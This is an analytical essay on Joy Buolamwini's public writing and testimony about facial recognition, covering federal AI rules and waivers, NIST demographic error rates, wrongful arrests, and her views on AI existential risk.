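On January 2, 2024, *The New York Times* published *How the Federal Government Can Rein In A.I. in Law Enforcement*, an essay by Buolamwini and the law professor Barry Friedman. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had drafted rules that required federal agencies to put safeguards around AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Buolamwini and Friedman (2024) welcomed the draft but objected to a provision that would have let a senior official waive a safeguard by arguing that it would hinder law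 enforcement.

The essay proposes reversing the burden of proof by requiring police agencies to provide "verifiable evidence" that a tool would not cause harm, worsen discrimination or violate rights. As support, it cites three people whom police arrested between 2019 and 2023 after false face matches. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police accused her of carjacking. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters, and Michael Oliver lost his job.

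The cases show how much damage a false match can do, but the proposed rules are poorly suited to them. All three came from investigations by Detroit's police, and rules for federal agencies do not bind city police. Better evidence about the software might not have helped Williams either. According to the Federation of American Scientists, investigators searched with a poor, shadowed image and never checked his alibi.

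Taken literally, the standard of proof is also impossible to meet, because no test can show that a tool will never cause harm. A workable version would require tests on the kind of pictures police use. Large labeled collections of such pictures do not exist, so the demand would keep many tools out of use for now. Buolamwini seems content with that, since she told the US Commission on Civil Rights two months later that "nonuse" was a realistic policy.

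OMB issued the final memorandum on March 28, 2024. The Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) says that the memorandum was stronger than the draft and included several requirements from the essay. Friedman founded the Policing Project, so this is partly a judgment on his own work. The memorandum kept the waivers, which let an agency's chief AI officer set aside a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, said that agencies kept "expansive discretion". Its lawyer Amos Toh told Federal News Network that the criteria were highly subjective and that agencies should never be able to waive some safeguards.

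Much would depend on who applied the rules. Axios asked Dimitri Kusnezov, a senior Homeland Security official, how a future administration might use waivers, and he said he could not predict anything beyond the end of the year (*Concerns mount over AI powered surveillance tech*, 2024). On April 3, 2025, OMB under President Trump replaced the memorandum (Friedler, 2026). The new one kept waivers on much the same terms but dropped a requirement that agencies, where practicable, let people opt out of some AI decisions in favor of a human. That requirement was the protection closest to what Buolamwini had asked for at the airport.

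### Agency above accuracy

Buolamwini (2024) explains her change of emphasis most fully in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, her written testimony to the Commission on Civil Rights that March. She writes that "even flawless facial recognition" would be dangerous, because a government that can track people precisely can target them by religion or by visits to an abortion clinic. "Even more important than accuracy is agency", she says, meaning that people must have a voice and a choice.

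Her best example is a public housing tenant with vision loss who nearly lost her home because cameras and face recognition suggested that she had lent her entry fob to someone else. She had in fact lent it to a friend who was bringing her groceries. The trouble came from using face recognition to enforce a petty rule, and a more accurate system would not have prevented it.

The testimony still uses error rates. Buolamwini cites NIST's results for the algorithm then at the top of its list. That algorithm falsely matched West African women aged 65 and over more than 3,000 times as often as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. Its false match rate for those women was 15 times the average for all groups. The larger ratio needs care because it compares the worst group with the best, and estimates for such narrow groups are noisy.

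By March 2025 another algorithm led the list, and the Federation of American Scientists puts its worst-case ratio at 358. Averages over broader groups are more informative. Across the top ten algorithms, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Grother's slides from June 2026 give newer figures for one algorithm, which falsely matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. These figures cover only men aged 20 to 35, so thin data on elderly women cannot explain the gap.

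Critics accept that the gaps exist but dispute how much they matter. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says that the weaker algorithms NIST tests are less likely to reach the market, but the ratios of 3,000 and 358 both come from algorithms that topped the list. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* argues more convincingly that the absolute differences between groups are often below one percentage point. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. He has an interest in saying so, but he also knows how customers use the product.

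How much the accuracy gaps between groups matter depends on the task. At a TSA checkpoint, a false match lets an impostor through, and honest travelers are harmed only if the software fails to recognize them. The oversight board's staff found that this happened to West Africans 0.21% of the time, 1.09 times the average rate. Bias against honest travelers is therefore a weak argument against checkpoint scans, and Buolamwini was right to base her argument on consent. In police searches, false matches cause the harm, and NIST warns that the gaps grow when the database contains many people from the affected group.

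Agency is harder to apply to the police, because they don't ask suspects for consent before searching for their faces. Voters or legislators would have to make the choice collectively, and not using face recognition has drawbacks. The Federation reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests with its help in five years, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The Federation had also counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

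The usual compromise is to let police run face searches but require a person to confirm any match. The Federation is skeptical of this because people also struggle with the faces that software gets wrong. New York's rules treat a match only as a lead, but its police still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

*WIRED* published Buolamwini's "The Battle for Biometric Privacy" six days after the *Times* essay. As of December 2025, the League's press page lists no later opinion piece by her. She has since made the argument mainly through testimony and the airport report.

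## Whom the essays reached and how they shaped the League's message

The first essay ran in print on page A25 of *The New York Times*, as Buolamwini noted in a footnote to her May 2019 testimony to the House of Representatives. Nobody appears to have published readership figures for it or for the later essays, though figures exist for some of her other work. Her TED talk about the white mask had passed 1 million views by the time of that testimony. MIT Media Lab's *Why AI Should Move Slow and Fix Things*, an interview about her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, gives a later count of more than 1.6 million. The Algorithmic Justice League says that a BBC program that interviewed her went out to 300 million viewers, but this looks more like the program's potential audience than a count of people who watched.

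Advocacy groups shared the 2018 essay. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a US group that campaigns for fair lending, posted the opening paragraphs, which cover the robot, the mask and the coded gaze. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced the passages on consent law, and MIT News quoted the closing appeal to "everyday people". Many of their readers probably cared about discrimination already. The second essay was more likely to reach people who didn't, because it ran in *TIME*'s optimism issue.

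### The essays in testimony to lawmakers

In 2019 Buolamwini cited her op-eds in *TIME* and *The New York Times* in the first paragraph of written testimony to three groups of legislators. These were the House oversight committee in May, the House science committee in June (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), and Massachusetts legislators in October (*Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538*, 2019). She used the same sentence each time and put the op-eds and her TED talk ahead of her studies, presumably because legislators who had never heard of the audits would know the two publications. She evidently expected the essays to impress lawmakers, but that doesn't show that any of them had read one.

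In June she also supported her argument by quoting the 2018 essay's passage on HireVue's video-interview software. In it, she had urged employers to check that the product was not amplifying bias from their past hiring, and warned that they might face lawsuits under the Civil Rights Act over its effect on women and minority applicants. Buolamwini told the committee that the software reportedly learned from an employer's current top performers, so if those people were much alike, it could learn to filter out applicants who were different. She then asked for more than she had in the passage, including testing by outsiders and consequences for companies that violate civil rights.

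Buolamwini's testimonies add some details missing from the 2019 *TIME* essay. In May, she specified the condition for ending the police moratorium, asking Congress to halt adoption "unless and until appropriate regulatory mechanisms are put in place". By October, she was supporting a moratorium on all government use of face surveillance in Massachusetts, and she told legislators there that the risks extended beyond the police.

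She also gave the science committee a better example of the exclusion overhead than the white mask. Uber periodically required its drivers to photograph themselves to verify their identity, and they lost working time because they had to pull over to do it. One transgender driver reported more than 100 such checks in 18 months. Counting checks is one way to measure the burden, although one driver's total means little without other drivers' totals for comparison.

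When Buolamwini submitted testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights in March 2024, her opening list of credentials included a film and a book but no longer the op-eds. She did, however, quote at length from the *Times* essay she wrote with Barry Friedman, for its account of three wrongful arrests.

### How the essays are built

Buolamwini's essays often follow the same sequence, which is easiest to see in the two she wrote for *TIME*.

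| Step | 2019 essay | 2023 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Personal scene | Software detects her face only when she wears a white mask | A gate agent tells her to step up to a camera |
| Concept | Exclusion overhead | Coerced consent |
| Measurement | Error rates of up to 1% for lighter-skinned men and 35% for darker-skinned women | 89% of surveyed travelers saw no sign about facial recognition |
| Main demand | A moratorium on police use | Spoken notice of the right to refuse, with penalties for coercion |

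The scene helps readers picture the problem, and the concept helps them recognize it elsewhere. The measurement is meant to show that it didn't happen only to her.

The steps in the 2019 essay did not fit together well because the scene, the error rates and the demand each mainly concerned a different task. This left the essay open to the objection that Amazon and ITIF had raised about the audit. The 2023 essay avoids the problem because every step concerns notice and consent at airports.

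In the 2024 essay, the three wrongful arrests serve the same purpose that Buolamwini's own experience did earlier. They suit an argument about policing better because she had not been arrested herself.

### Why she wrote for the public

In an excerpt from *Unmasking AI* on Literary Hub, Buolamwini explains why she did not want to rely on research papers alone. Papers could reach academics and people in the AI industry, but she also wanted to reach the public and elected officials, who might adopt a system for its promised efficiency without knowing about its biases. She was thinking of police departments and of officials in India who were using biometrics to distribute government benefits. She reasoned that companies would not tell them about these biases because sales pitches leave out a product's shortcomings.

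Buolamwini's first attempt was comic. She and Deborah Raji ran photographs of the cast of *Black Panther* through five companies' systems. IBM's software guessed that Angela Bassett, then in her late fifties, was between 18 and 24. Visitors to the lab smiled, but Buolamwini felt superheroes were too far from everyday life. She moved on to Michelle Obama, Serena Williams, Oprah Winfrey and historical figures such as Sojourner Truth, whom Google's system labeled a "gentleman".

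Buolamwini drafted a script for a video explaining the results. A teaching assistant in a film class asked whether she had considered a poem instead, and she turned the script into "AI, Ain't I A Woman?". She reads the poem over recordings of the companies' own online demonstrations getting the faces wrong. She calls such a recording a "counter-demo", the reverse of a product launch where Steve Jobs showed carefully chosen examples of what an iPhone could do. She chose her examples too, but at the time anyone with a photograph and an internet connection could try the same demonstrations.

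Buolamwini had worried that colleagues would take her research less seriously if she let them see her art. But in a 2025 interview on the podcast *Design Matters*, she said that moving "from performance metrics to performance arts" carried the message around the world. MIT News quotes an essay she wrote for *The Boston Globe* after completing her doctorate in 2022, in which she describes herself as an artist who had learned "the power of the personal when addressing the seemingly technical".

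### From "inclusive" to "accountable"

In the *Globe* essay, Buolamwini insists that "the option to halt a project" must always be available, even when the people behind a harmful tool meant well.

Buolamwini's discussions of an Amazon hiring tool show how her emphasis changed. The tool learned from ten years of the company's hiring data and ranked résumés lower if they contained the word "women's". In her June 2019 testimony, she used the case to argue for rigorous evaluation and outside accountability. In a passage from *Unmasking AI* that MIT Sloan reproduces, she stresses that Amazon did not adopt the tool after its engineers failed to remove the bias, and draws the lesson that stopping is "a viable and necessary option".

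The League's stated aim changed over the same period. In all three 2019 testimonies, Buolamwini wrote that she had established the League to create a world with "more ethical and inclusive technology". In the 2024 testimony, she kept almost all of the sentence but changed this phrase to "more equitable and accountable technology". The sentence describes why she founded the League, so she had in effect revised its original purpose, which in 2016 was a call for "Inclusive Code".

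The new wording fits the later essays better. "Inclusive" suggests making a system work for more people, and Buolamwini no longer wanted some of these systems to work for anyone. "Accountable" implies that someone has to answer for the harm and can be made to stop. She told the *Globe*'s podcast, as quoted by MIT News, that she had gone from asking for more accurate systems to asking people to "reexamine the ways in which we create AI".

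Both new words had appeared in the last lines of the 2018 essay, where Buolamwini urged readers to demand "transparency, equity and accountability". The essay used this language before the League's mission statement did, but it may not have been the source, because researchers in the field already used such terms widely. As of 2025, the League's website still used the old words too, with the hashtags #InclusiveAI and #EthicalAI next to #EquitableAI and #AccountableAI.

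Sasha Costanza-Chock, the League's director of research and design, explained what the newer aim requires in an opinion piece for the design magazine *Icon*. The requirements include independent auditors, redress for people harmed by AI, and "lines we will not cross", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable however well the system works. The League's campaigns increasingly target such uses. The League opposes face scans at airport checkpoints and has called on the National Football League to end facial recognition in stadiums.

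### The excoded and the argument about future catastrophe

Buolamwini uses the word "excoded" for the people the League speaks for, those whom AI systems harm or shut out. Before she had the word, she held up a shield with the League's logo in her TED talk and said that the League would fight for people harmed by AI. The League later gave Robert Williams its first Gender Shades Justice Award "for being excoded". Detroit police had arrested him after a false face match.

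The term "excoded" has grown very broad. In a 2023 interview with Nabiha Syed, *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, Buolamwini applied it to people wrongly arrested, to workers whose professions AI threatens, and to the actor Tom Hanks, whose AI-generated double had advertised a service he did not endorse. "We can all be excoded", she said. This breadth gives more people a reason to care, but a word that covers both Hanks and a pregnant woman in a holding cell does little to identify who suffers most. The essays are more precise when they name the person and the system.

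The excoded are also central to her disagreement with people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from the book, Buolamwini (2023) said she did not believe that AI systems pose this risk by themselves as superintelligent agents, meaning systems far more capable than people. She argued that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones because they are real, and pointed to false criminal suspicions, police robots and cars that track pedestrians badly, all of which can already endanger lives.

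That last step does not follow, because the fact that one harm has already happened does not show how likely or how large a different harm might be. Her examples also rest on different kinds of evidence. Police have arrested people because of false face matches, but the racial gap in pedestrian tracking that she described to Congress in 2019 came from tests of detection software, not from accident records.

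Her argument about priorities is stronger. In AIPressRoom's repost of the same excerpt, she objects that treating hypothetical harms as more important diverts money and lawmakers' attention from present ones. Flux (2023) offers some support, complaining that recent reports on existential risk had mentioned neither her work nor that of her peers. But the government was paying attention to both kinds of harm that year. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), Buolamwini advised President Biden before his executive order on AI, and she told Syed she was encouraged that the order built on earlier principles that included protection from algorithmic discrimination.

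She also challenged companies that say they fear AI could end humanity to prove that fear is real by not releasing the tools in question. Here she applies the option to halt, from her *Globe* essay, to a danger she doubts. A company might answer that a less careful rival would release something similar anyway, but that is a reason for a law binding all companies, which Buolamwini would probably welcome. She already supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so she objects less to preventing deadly AI than to the idea that the main threat is a machine acting on its own.

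### How much the essays changed

Buolamwini's studies, talks and essays carried much the same message, and many other people were campaigning at the same time. By May 2019, Amazon employees and shareholders, civil rights groups and the Congressional Black Caucus had objected to the company's face software, as Buolamwini told the House. San Francisco had just banned city agencies from using facial recognition. By October, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had also passed bans, and California had placed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras. Buolamwini cited these measures as signs of growing public awareness and did not credit her essays with them.

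*Coded Bias*, a documentary that follows Buolamwini's campaign, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020. That May, Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM's exit from the market and Amazon's pause followed within weeks. The timing suggests that the protests triggered these decisions, since the first essay was already two years old. But the companies also needed a reason to connect racist policing with their own software, which Buolamwini and other campaigners had spent those two years providing.

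Buolamwini has described the result in stronger terms over time. In 2023 she told Syed that all the US companies she had audited had "stepped back" from selling facial recognition to police "in varying capacities". In 2025 she said on *Design Matters* that they had stopped. The earlier version is safer, because Amazon had announced only a pause.

The studies' effects are easier to trace than those of the essays. The BBC, for example, used procedures from Gender Shades to test the British government's online passport photo checker. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, the BBC found that the checker was more than twice as likely to flag photos of darker-skinned women for failing the rules as photos of lighter-skinned men. Among the essays, the evidence for a specific effect is strongest for the one Buolamwini wrote with Friedman, which shares requirements with the final federal rules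 on AI.

Buolamwini said on *Design Matters* that after the League showed its airport survey to the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, the department committed to adding a notice about opting out to checkpoint screens.
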